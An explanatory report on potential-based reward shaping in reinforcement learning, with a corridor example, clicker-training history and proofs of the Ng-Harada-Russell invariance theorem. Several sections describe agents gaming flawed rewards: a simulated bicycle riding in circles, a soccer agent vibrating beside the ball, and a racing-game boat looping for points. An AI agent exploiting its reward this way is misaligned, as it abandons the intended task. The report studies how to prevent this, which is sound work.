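# Potential-based shaping: when rewarding predictive cues leaves optimal behavior unchanged

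## What does it mean to reward a cue, and why would anyone do it?

Potential-based shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a learner, usually a program, can find good behavior by trial and error. The designer gives the learner extra reward for making progress, on top of the reward for finishing the job. Roughly, the designer assigns a number, called the potential, to every situation the learner can be in, then adds reward when the potential rises and subtracts reward when it falls. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that extra rewards of this kind don't change which behavior is best. Without knowing more about the task, the designer can't be sure that's true of other kinds.

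Dog trainers reward progress with a clicker, a small noisemaker whose sound signals that food is coming. After a while, the dog will work for the click. Whether this is harmless depends on exactly how the click affects the learner, and a few definitions make the question precise.

### A corridor with a light in it

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning as a loop. At each step the learner is in a state *s* (its present situation), takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*, which is a single number, and arrives in a next state *s′*. One step is written (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*). For a chess program, the state is the position on the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the natural reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The task reward is the reward that defines what the learner is supposed to achieve.

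Suppose a learner moves through a corridor with three places, called Start, Light and Food. From Start it can go only to Light. From Light it can go back to Start or on to Food. Moving to Food gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode (one complete run). No other move gives a reward.

A policy π is a rule that gives the learner's action in each state, π(*s*) = *a*. The learner has no choice at Start, so a policy for the corridor only has to specify the action at Light. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more.

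"Earns more" needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so that the total is

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

In the corridor, γ is 0.9. The food counts as 10 if the next move brings it, 9 if it takes two moves, and 8.1 if it takes three. Discounting favors short routes and keeps the total finite in tasks that never end.

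The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect from that state onward. Where every move has a certain outcome, as in the corridor, the value is the reward of the next move plus the discounted value of the place to which it leads:

*V*(*s*) = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*)

When the outcome is random, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible outcomes. Values depend on the policy, and the most important are those under the optimal policy. Nothing follows Food, so its value is 0, and we can compute the other values in the corridor by working backwards.

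| Move | Reward now | Discounted value of next place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light to Food | 10 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 10 |
| Start to Light | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Light back to Start | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 8.1 |

At Light, going on to Food is worth 10 and turning back is worth 8.1, so the best route is Start, Light, Food. Light has a value of 10 and Start a value of 9, even though reaching Light gives no reward. Light's value is a forecast of the reward to come, and much of the trouble with cues comes from confusing such a forecast with a reward the agent actually receives.

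### Why late reward makes for slow learning

A learner that doesn't know the corridor has to find the food first. If it picks at random between its two options at Light, it needs four moves on average to get from Start to Food. This average grows with the square of the distance, so in a corridor with the same design but a hundred moves long, it is 10,000. In harder tasks, random behavior may never succeed. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, gives the example of a dog that is supposed to fetch its owner's slippers. If the owner rewards only the completed task, the dog may never do it.

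Finding the food once isn't enough, either, because the learner still has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Many algorithms do this with the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V* stands for the learner's current estimates, which may be wrong. A positive error means things turned out better than estimated, so the learner raises the estimate.

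Suppose all estimates in the corridor begin at 0, and the learner walks straight to the food, correcting each estimate by the full error. On the first run, the move from Start to Light gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for Start doesn't change. The move from Light to Food gives an error of 10, which raises the estimate for Light to 10. On the second run, the move from Start to Light gives an error of 9, which brings the estimate for Start to its correct value. Each run therefore corrects the estimate for a place one move further back from the food. If Start were a hundred moves from Food, the learner would need a hundred runs. It would need even more in an uncertain world, where it shouldn't correct by the full error every time.

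Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, simulated a harder case. The simulated animal found a morsel of food on 30% of trials, but the benefit, one unit of reward, came only at the end of a chain of ten states that stood in for digestion. Each update corrected an estimate by a tenth of its error. The estimate for the starting state climbed slowly and unsteadily towards its correct value of 0.3. Dayan attributes this to the rarity of the morsel and the small corrections, but larger corrections would have made the estimates swing more widely. Programs can also keep a fading record of recently visited states and credit them all at once, which helps but adds a lot of noise over long gaps.

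These difficulties remain despite large gains in computing power. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists sparse and delayed rewards among the causes of slow learning.

Rarer rewards don't necessarily slow an animal's learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone and then gave them sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed about 94 pairings to learn what the tone meant, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed about nine, so the total training time was about the same. This is hard to explain with models in which each pairing produces a fixed amount of learning. But the sugar water followed the tone within a second or so, whatever the mouse did, so the mice faced neither the long delay nor the search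 that makes a long corridor hard.

### Clickers and successive approximations

Animal trainers ran into both problems before programmers did. In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. As Sutton and Barto retell it, they waited a long time for a swipe they could reward. Then they began rewarding anything that faintly resembled one, at first just looking at the ball, and later only closer and closer matches. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of its box. Skinner called this method of successive approximations "shaping". According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the word first appeared in print in an article Skinner wrote in 1951.

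In that article, *How to Teach Animals*, Skinner also warned that a reward loses much of its effect if it comes even one second late, and nobody can get food to a dog that quickly. The remedy is a conditioned reinforcer, a stimulus that strengthens behavior because it has regularly come with reward. Skinner recommended a toy noisemaker called a cricket. The trainer sounds the cricket and tosses a piece of food, waits half a minute, and repeats until the dog turns to the feeding spot as soon as it hears the sound. The trainer can then use the sound to reinforce an action the instant it happens. To get a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, the trainer first sounds the cricket for any movement, then for turning towards the cupboard, then only for coming nearer, and finally for movements of the nose towards the handle. Skinner estimated that a beginner could teach this in five minutes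 or less.

Peterson doubts that Skinner had ever trained a dog this way when he wrote that. A writer for *LOOK* magazine was also skeptical, and brought him a Dalmatian called Agnes. Skinner paired the flash of the photographer's lamp with cubes of beef, then used the flash to mark higher and higher jumps. In twenty minutes Agnes was running up the wall, though Peterson points out that Dalmatians like to jump, so Skinner had some luck. The method later spread to pet owners and zoos, and *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* credits Karen Pryor with popularizing it as clicker training. Despite its popularity, it is not certain that a clicker teaches dogs faster than food alone.

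"Shaping" has a broader meaning in reinforcement learning than in Skinner's work, where the trainer keeps changing what counts as good enough to reward. Parr remarks that this may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but that it is not clear anyone would want to do it with a robot. Programmers have often preferred to add a supplement to the reward once and leave it unchanged. In this report, "cue reward" is the general term for such a supplement, given when the learner reaches a state or signal that predicts task reward. An example is giving the learner 3 extra units of reward each time it reaches Light.

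The 3-unit reward lacks two safeguards that Skinner's click has, though the two may look alike. Skinner's dog gets food after every click, so it cannot collect clicks without getting food, but a learner in the corridor can collect the 3 units and never go on to Food. Skinner's trainer also stops rewarding a glance at the cupboard once the dog glances at it readily, but the 3 units remain available throughout training. Sutton and Barto therefore advise against rewarding subgoals. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them while losing the game, and some learners have gone in circles to collect the same bonus repeatedly.

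### Three things a cue can do

So far the light and the click have played several roles at once. A cue can signal that reward is coming, which changes what the learner expects. It can act as a reward, which strengthens whatever the learner did to produce it. It can also trigger a response directly, as when an animal approaches a cue that predicts food. Dayan stresses that these automatic responses occur whether or not they help to obtain anything.

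Psychologists have a standard test for the second role. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* defines a reinforcer as an event that changes how often a response occurs when the event depends on that response. The glossary of *The amygdala* describes a procedure for testing this. The experimenter first pairs a cue, such as a tone, with food. The experimenter then stops providing food and gives the animal two new levers, one that produces the tone and one that does nothing. If the animal comes to prefer the lever that produces the tone, the tone is a conditioned reinforcer.

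This test can distinguish a cue that is rewarding from one that is only informative. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, one cue had only ever predicted a second cue, which the experimenters had paired with food. The first cue therefore indirectly predicted food, yet rats pressed no more for it than for a control cue. They did press for the second cue, so the test could detect a preference in these animals.

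A cue can also predict reward without triggering approach to the cue. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience to Reward Cues* draws on 1,878 rats for which a cue predicted food perfectly. Only about 35% of them reliably approached the cue, a habit known as sign-tracking. A cue that animals don't approach can still be rewarding. In *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014) compared a lever with a tone as the signal for food. Some rats approached the lever and others did not. With the tone, every rat went to where the food would arrive, but the tone still worked well as a conditioned reinforcer in both groups.

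In ordinary life the roles tend to occur together. In the large rat sample, the animals most attracted to a cue were also the most willing to work for it, and *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* treats attracting an animal and reinforcing new actions as two properties of a single kind of "incentive" stimulus. An observer who sees a rat hurry towards a light cannot tell from that alone which role the light is playing.

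A cue can pass the lever test without giving any reward itself. Suppose the corridor learner already has the right value for Light, and someone adds a lever that moves it to Light from a place with an estimated value of 0. Pulling the lever produces a prediction error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which strengthens lever-pulling even though Light still gives no reward. Sutton and Barto describe the prediction error as a conditioned reinforcement signal for this reason. So "conditioned reinforcer" describes a cue's effect on behavior, which may come from a prediction of later reward as easily as from an extra reward attached to the cue.

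These are hard to tell apart in experiments. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, discusses a study by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue predicted sugar water and then learned that the sugar water made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever for the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself, not just a means to food. The result counts against the idea that the rats pressed because they wanted the sugar water. It is weaker evidence for Rigoli's conclusion, because the rats would also have kept pressing if they were still relying on a forecast formed before the sickness.

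These roles are easier to keep apart in a program, because the designer specifies each one separately. Light serves as information if the learner's estimate for it is 10, and it triggers a response if the designer has built the learner to step towards any light it sees. It is a reward in its own right only if the designer adds a cue reward to the 0 that the learner now receives there. Only the cue reward changes the sums that determine which policy is optimal, and the designer has good reason to add one if the learner is taking too long to find the food by chance. Which rewards can the designer attach to Light without changing the best route from Start to Food?

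## What happened when agents were paid for getting closer?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal a kilometer away. They rewarded the agent whenever it got closer to the goal. In their first experiments, it rode in circles around the starting point.

### A bicycle that went around in circles

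Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing half of the bicycle problem. At each step the learner receives five numbers: the angle of the handlebars and its rate of change, and the bicycle's tilt and the speed and acceleration of that tilt. It then chooses how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to lean, from nine combinations. The reward is −1 if the bicycle falls over and 0 otherwise. To succeed, the learner has to stay up for 1,000 seconds, covering 2.8 km at about 10 km an hour.

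At that speed, the goal is about six minutes away. *Toward Self-Driving Bicycles Using State-of-the-Art Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* appears to use the same physical model, with a 60 kg cyclist on a 15 kg bicycle, and simulates it in steps of 0.025 seconds. At that step length, the ride to the goal takes more than 14,000 steps. A learner that steers at random is very unlikely to get there, even if it never falls.

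Randløv and Alstrøm used an algorithm called Sarsa(λ), which estimates the value of each action in each state, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), instead of one value for each state. Its name comes from the five things used in each update: the state, action, reward, next state and next action. The prediction error has the same form as before, with action values in place of state values.

λ controls how quickly the learner's record of its recent choices fades. For the balancing task, Randløv set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95, so a choice loses about 6% of its remaining credit with each step. After 40 steps, less than a tenth is left. The learner can therefore connect a fall with the wobble that caused it, but not a turn of the handlebars with a goal minutes away.

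Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away from it. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters. In a passage that Toryn Klassen quotes in his slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they explain that their reward function rewarded the circling.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the learner gets 1 unit of reward for each meter the bicycle moves closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. On a circle with a radius of 30 meters, the bicycle gets about 60 meters closer during one half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. The learner therefore gets about 60 units per lap, even though the bicycle ends up where it started. If the learner also lost 1 unit for each meter the bicycle moved away, the total reward for a lap would be zero.

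Circling was not necessarily the best policy under this reward. In the simplified version, a straight ride earns about three times as much per meter as a circle, until the bicycle reaches the goal and the run ends. Even with no discounting and no reward for arriving, the circling bicycle would need about 19 minutes to exceed the straight ride's total of 1,000 units, and discounting favors the straight ride further. The learner may have found circling first and then had it reinforced with every lap.

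Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the combined problem by using one network to keep the bicycle balanced and another to steer it to the goal.

### A soccer player that wouldn't leave the ball

Ng, Harada and Russell discuss the bicycle and a soccer-playing agent in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Possession matters in soccer, so the agent got a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

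The agent came from David Andre and Astro Teller, who entered a team in the simulation league of the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. In *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), they describe producing the team by genetic programming, which means generating many programs, scoring them, and recombining the ones that score well. They don't mention the vibrating agent there, so the story depends on Ng and colleagues' brief account.

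The scoring system that Andre and Teller do describe would have prevented the problem. Early teams hardly ever score, so besides goals, they gave teams credit for getting near the ball, kicking it, and keeping it out of their own half. But they scaled each item to outweigh all the lesser ones combined. Kicking could add at most a hundredth of a point to a player's score over a whole game, however often it kicked, while each goal was worth a full point. Andre and Teller stress that after a team learned to score goals, the lesser items had no appreciable effect.

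Their team finished in the middle of the field, with a win, a loss and a draw. It drew against a much stronger side by using an offside trap that had evolved in practice games against the 1997 champions. Nothing on the list rewarded offside traps, so this skill came from the pressure to score and win.

A ceiling on reward is easy to apply when the designer scores a whole game at the end. It is harder when the learner gets its reward step by step, because the program has to track how much reward it has already given, and the learner's state has to include that total. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to the learner would give different rewards.

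### The same loop in the corridor

We have enough numbers to work out the best policy exactly for the corridor, but not for the bicycle or soccer agent. Suppose the learner now gets a cue reward of 3 each time it arrives at Light and loses nothing when it leaves. This is called a flat bonus. As before, moving to Food gives 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9.

A learner that has just arrived at Light keeps its 3 units whatever it does next, so they don't affect the choice. If it goes straight to Food, it gets 10. It could instead go back to Start, return to Light, and then go to Food. The second arrival at Light comes after one step of delay, so its 3 units are worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The food comes two steps later than it would have, so it is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The detour is therefore worth 10.8, more than the 10 from going straight to Food.

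After the detour, though, the learner is back at Light with the same options and the same numbers. If one detour was worth taking, so is the next. The best policy is to go back and forth forever and never eat. Call the value of doing this *W*. One round trip gives 2.7, and then the whole situation repeats two steps later:

*W* = 2.7 + 0.81*W*

*W* = 2.7 / 0.19 ≈ 14.2

The learner therefore gets a reward of about 14.2 by ignoring the food and 10 by eating it. No learning algorithm can fix this, because a better one would only find the loop more reliably.

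A smaller bonus would have been harmless. If the bonus is *b*, one detour followed by eating is worth 0.9*b* + 8.1, and eating at once is worth 10. Eating wins as long as

0.9*b* + 8.1 < 10

*b* < 1.9 / 0.9 ≈ 2.11

The 1.9 is the cost of putting off the meal by two steps. Below the threshold, the bonus doesn't make up for this cost.

| Flat bonus at Light | Eating at once | Going back and forth forever | Best policy |
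|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.7 | Eat |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | Eat |
| 2.11 | 10 | 10.0 | Almost a tie |
| 3 | 10 | 14.2 | Never eat |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. The best policy goes straight to the food with a bonus of 2.10 but never reaches it with a bonus of 2.12. A designer who saw good results with a bonus of 2 and raised it slightly to speed up learning could cross the threshold without warning.

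### Positive cycles

The general cause is a positive cycle, a loop of states whose added rewards sum to more than zero, so an agent gains reward by repeating it. In the corridor, the loop from Start to Light and back adds 3 units each time. Other examples are the bicycle's lap and touching the ball, stepping back and touching it again.

A positive cycle doesn't always change the best policy. With a bonus of 1 at Light the cycle is still there, but delaying the food costs more than the cycle brings in. It is therefore tempting to keep the bonus and make the task reward bigger. If the food gives *R* instead of 10, the same calculation puts the threshold at

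*b* = *R*(1 − γ²) / γ

Raising the food reward *R* to 100 moves the threshold to 21.1, so a bonus of 3 becomes harmless. But if the discount factor γ is 0.99, as in Randløv's balancing task, the threshold for the same reward falls to about 2.01, and a bonus of 3 is too large again. A learner that gives more weight to the future loses less by putting off the food, so a smaller bonus can distract it.

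Without discounting, even a huge reward for reaching the goal doesn't stop the learner from putting it off. Klassen gives an example in his slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A step back followed by a step forward therefore gives −2 + 3 = 1. The learner can repeat this as often as it likes and still collect the 100 afterwards, so it always gets more by waiting.

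The threshold also falls as the food gets farther from the cue. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the food still gives 10, but is 20 moves beyond Light instead of one. Its discounted value at Light is then only about 1.35, and the threshold drops to 0.29. This is a problem because designers usually add a cue reward when the task reward takes a long time to arrive. To choose a small enough bonus, the designer needs to know roughly what the task reward is worth from the cue, which is one of the things the learner is supposed to find out.

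Even a bonus below the threshold can cause trouble during learning. The sums above apply to a learner that has already found the food. If it hasn't, its estimate for moving there may still be 0, so a bonus of 1 at Light looks much better. Random exploration may eventually correct the mistake, but it may take too long.

Sometimes the designer leaves out the task reward entirely. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent went in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Adding a reward for finishing would have helped only if it was worth more than the points from circling. People can create similar loops when they give the rewards themselves.

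### How common are such rewards?

Designers still use rewards that resemble those in the well-known cautionary tales of the bicycle and the soccer agent. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a humanoid robot gets a reward for its speed towards the ball. The design follows the strategy of making the task reward large, with a weight of 1,000 on scoring a goal and 0.05 on speed towards the ball. Ignoring discounting, a robot moving towards the ball at one unit of speed would need 20,000 steps to earn as much as it gets for one goal.

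*Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) caps the reward for ball speed at 6 to stop the robot from exploiting it with excessively hard kicks. It also gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the robot's head camera has the ball in view. A robot could collect this reward indefinitely by standing still and looking at the ball. That need not do much harm, because a robot can watch the ball while it plays, but it becomes a problem if the robot has to give up a kick to keep collecting the reward.

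The best evidence on how often designers check for such problems comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications, including all the relevant work they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected driving venues. They looked for shaping, meaning rewards that encourage a particular way of driving instead of measuring how the drive turned out. They classed shaping as unsafe for learning, as opposed to likely to cause collisions, unless the designers followed a method with a known guarantee or argued persuasively that it was harmless. A typical guarantee is that the extra rewards leave the set of optimal policies unchanged.

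Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, and thought that another 2 arguably did. They studied 10 publications more closely, in most cases by corresponding with the researchers, and 8 of those 10 were among the 13. None of the 8 separated the shaping rewards from the true reward, and none discussed a guarantee. Only 2 acknowledged using shaping. One of these, by Jaritz and colleagues, also reported that their simulated cars took worse lines than they could have, partly because the reward kept them in the center of the track.

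The counts involve some judgment, as Knox and colleagues admit, because there is no agreed "true" reward for driving. We also can't tell from them how many of these rewards contain a positive cycle. A reward for passing other vehicles might contain one, if a car could drop back and pass the same vehicle again. A car can't gain reward from a lane-change penalty by driving in a loop, but the penalty can still change which behavior is best. Knox and colleagues point out that it would discourage a car from moving over to leave more room for a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

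An added reward can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the learner can reach. This damage is harder to spot than a bicycle going around in circles, because a designer who watches only the speed of learning will think the reward is working. Reporting the total reward that finished policies earn would help, but only 3 of the 8 publications did so. In the other five, it is hard to tell whether a car that crashes often learned badly or learned what the reward encouraged.

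## What does the shaping theorem say, and why is it true?

The circling bicycle gained reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell fix this by penalizing the learner when it leaves a good place. If the learner discounts future rewards, a penalty equal to the reward for arriving is slightly too small, and their formula corrects for this.

### The statement

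Let Φ(*s*) be the potential that the designer has given to state *s*. Whenever the learner moves from *s* to *s′*, it gets a shaping reward on top of the task reward:

*F*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The learner gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The action *a* affects this shaping reward only through the state it leads to.

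The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of tasks like the corridor. Such a process has a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If the designer replaces the task reward *R* with *R* + *F* and changes nothing else, exactly the same policies are optimal as before.

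The first half guards against failures like the circling bicycle, because any best policy for the shaped reward is also a best policy for the real task. The second half means that every best policy for the real task remains best under the shaped reward.

If γ is less than 1, there are no further conditions. Without discounting, the task must have a final state that the learner can't leave and that gives no more reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. The corridor would not meet this last condition, because a learner can go back and forth between Start and Light forever. The end of an episode also needs its own rule, which in the corridor is to give Food a potential of 0.

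*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong about which states are close to the goal. The designer also doesn't need to know how the world responds to the learner's actions. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the task, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave optimal behavior unchanged, though this needs some qualification.

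### A potential for the corridor

Suppose Light has a potential of 3, and Start and Food have potentials of 0. As before, γ is 0.9 and moving to Food gives a reward of 10.

| Move | Shaping reward | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Light | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Light back to Start | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Light to Food | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 10 | 7 |

Arriving at Light gives 2.7 and leaving costs 3. The cost comes one step later, so from Start it counts as 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and a round trip gives

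2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0

If the penalty for leaving were only 2.7, the round trip would give 2.7 − 0.9 × 2.7 = 0.27, and the learner could collect a small net reward on every lap. The γ in the formula removes this surplus.

The route to the food is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9 from Start, the same as with no cue reward. At Light, eating is worth 7 and turning back is worth −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1. Without the cue reward, these values were 10 and 8.1. Both have fallen by 3, so eating is still better by 1.9.

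With a flat bonus of 3, starting from Light and going back and forth forever was worth 14.2. With the potential-based bonus, each round trip from Light is worth −3 + 0.9 × 2.7 = −0.57, and repeating it forever is worth −0.57 / 0.19 = −3, so the best policy is to eat.

The flat bonus became harmful above about 2.11, but a potential has no such threshold. If Light had a potential of 300, arriving would give 270 and moving on to Food would give 10 − 300 = −290. The route would still be worth 270 − 0.9 × 290 = 9 from Start. A potential this large might make learning harder, but it wouldn't change what the learner should do.

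### A proof by subtraction

The first proof uses the Bellman equation, which is a general version of the working backwards that gave us the values in the corridor. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and behaving optimally afterwards. Then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

E stands for the average over the possible next states, and "max" picks the best next action *a′*. When γ is less than 1, only one set of numbers satisfies this equation for every state and action.

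As Klassen sets out the proof in his slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, we subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides. Inside the brackets, we also add γΦ(*s′*) and take it away again:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) + γ max (*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s′*))]

We can move the subtracted Φ(*s′*) inside the max because it is the same for every next action. Lowering every option by the same amount lowers the best one by that amount and doesn't change which one is best.

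The shaping reward *F* has now appeared in the middle of the equation. If we write *Q̂* for *Q* − Φ, the equation becomes

*Q̂*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *F*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ max *Q̂*(*s′*, *a′*)]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaped reward. It has only one solution, so *Q̂*, the old values minus Φ(*s*), must give the optimal action values for that task. The same amount is subtracted from every action's value in a given state, so whichever action was best before is still best. This is why the values of both options at Light fell by 3 in the corridor.

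*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) applies the same argument to a shaping reward multiplied by a constant η. The action values in state *s* then fall by ηΦ(*s*) instead of Φ(*s*), and this amount is still the same for every action. A designer can therefore change the strength of the shaping without a new proof that optimal behavior stays the same.

### A proof by adding up a path

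The second proof is shorter and doesn't mention optimal behavior. Take any path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(*s*₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(*s*₁). These cancel. The second and third brackets cancel in the same way at *s*₂, and so on down the path. After *n* steps, only the two ends are left:

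γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum because it collapses like a folding telescope. If the path goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. If the path ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is zero. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀), which the learner can't influence because it doesn't choose where it starts. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) concludes that the totals with and without shaping differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

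In the corridor, the shaping rewards add up to 0 on every route from Start and to −3 on every route from Light, whether the agent goes straight to the food, eats after fifty detours, or never eats.

Because the result holds for each path separately, it also covers some learners that the original theorem doesn't. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents that could see only a small window of the surrounding grid. The 1999 theorem covers policies that choose actions from the full state, which these agents couldn't see. But the shaping rewards along a path add up to the same total whatever the agent could see, so shaping can't favor one such policy over another. This guarantee was only approximate in their experiments, because they stopped unfinished episodes after 324 steps. With γ at 0.99, the remaining γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) term could then be about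 4% of the largest potential.

### What happens to the policies that aren't optimal

The telescoping argument works equally well for bad policies. For any policy, good or bad, shaping changes the value of each state by the same amount:

new *V*(*s*) = old *V*(*s*) − Φ(*s*)

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the potential as a credit attached to each state, which any policy starting there loses. They also prove that shaping doesn't change a policy's advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the policy would normally do in that state. Under the best policy in the corridor, turning back at Light has an advantage of 8.1 − 10 = −1.9 without shaping and 5.1 − 7 = −1.9 with it.

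So shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies and the differences between their scores. This matters because learning programs rarely find an exactly optimal policy. If shaping preserved only the best policy, a learner could get close to the best score on the shaped reward and still do terribly at the real task.

For example, in the corridor with a flat bonus of 2.10, just under the threshold, eating at once from Light is worth 10 and going back and forth forever is worth about 9.95. A learner that settled for going back and forth would never eat, but its score would be within 0.05 of the best possible. With a potential of 3 at Light instead of the flat bonus, eating is worth 7 and going back and forth is worth −3, so the gap is 10, the same as with no cue reward.

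Skalse and Abate extend the result to the "soft" action values that some algorithms use to keep a learner's choices partly random. These values also fall by Φ(*s*).

The theorem also suggests setting Φ equal to the optimal value of each state, since subtracting it then leaves an optimal value of zero everywhere. In the corridor, the potential would be 9 for Start, 10 for Light and 0 for Food.

| Move | Shaping reward | Task reward | Total |
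|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Light | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light to Food | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Light back to Start | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 | 0 | −1.9 |

The right moves earn zero reward, and the wrong move immediately loses 1.9, which is the amount lost by delaying the meal. The learner no longer has to look ahead, because the next step's reward is enough to tell a good move from a bad one. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, define a "reward horizon", roughly the number of decisions a learner has to make before it gets accurate feedback. Here the horizon is one move, and it would still be one move in a corridor with a hundred places.

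A designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train a learner to find them, so the practical advice is to use the best available estimate of them as the potential. Ng and colleagues add that a potential can be useful even if it is far from the optimal values.

### Can a loop still give reward?

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that single steps in a loop can give positive shaping reward, and that the theorem only means no policy gains by going around the loop. This corrects a summary people sometimes give, that a loop gives no shaping reward.

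By the telescoping sum, a loop of *L* steps that starts and ends in *s*₀ gives a total shaping reward of (γ^*L* − 1)Φ(*s*₀), as Khabibullaev and Dandekar note. This total is zero only if Φ(*s*₀) is zero or there is no discounting. When γ is less than 1, γ^*L* − 1 is negative, so the total is positive if Φ(*s*₀) is also negative.

For example, suppose Light has a potential of −3 instead of 3. Arriving now gives −2.7 and leaving gives 3. A round trip from Light gives 3 − 0.9 × 2.7 = 0.57, which is positive, as in the bicycle example, but the learner gains nothing by repeating it. Going back and forth forever gives a total of 0.57 / 0.19 = 3, while going straight to Food gives the same 3 at once, plus 10 for the food. A positive cycle is dangerous when the learner has to keep going around to get the reward, but here the cycle only spreads out reward that the learner would have received anyway.

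Skalse and Abate point out that adding a fixed amount to the reward on every step, in a task that never ends, is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state. If γ is 0.9 and every state has a potential of −10, shaping adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to each step. The learner then gets this extra reward on every step, whether it goes around a loop or does anything else.

Wiewiora (2003) writes that under potential-based shaping, no cycle yields a net benefit. This is correct if "net benefit" means an advantage over other behavior, but not if it means the sum of the rewards on one lap of the cycle.

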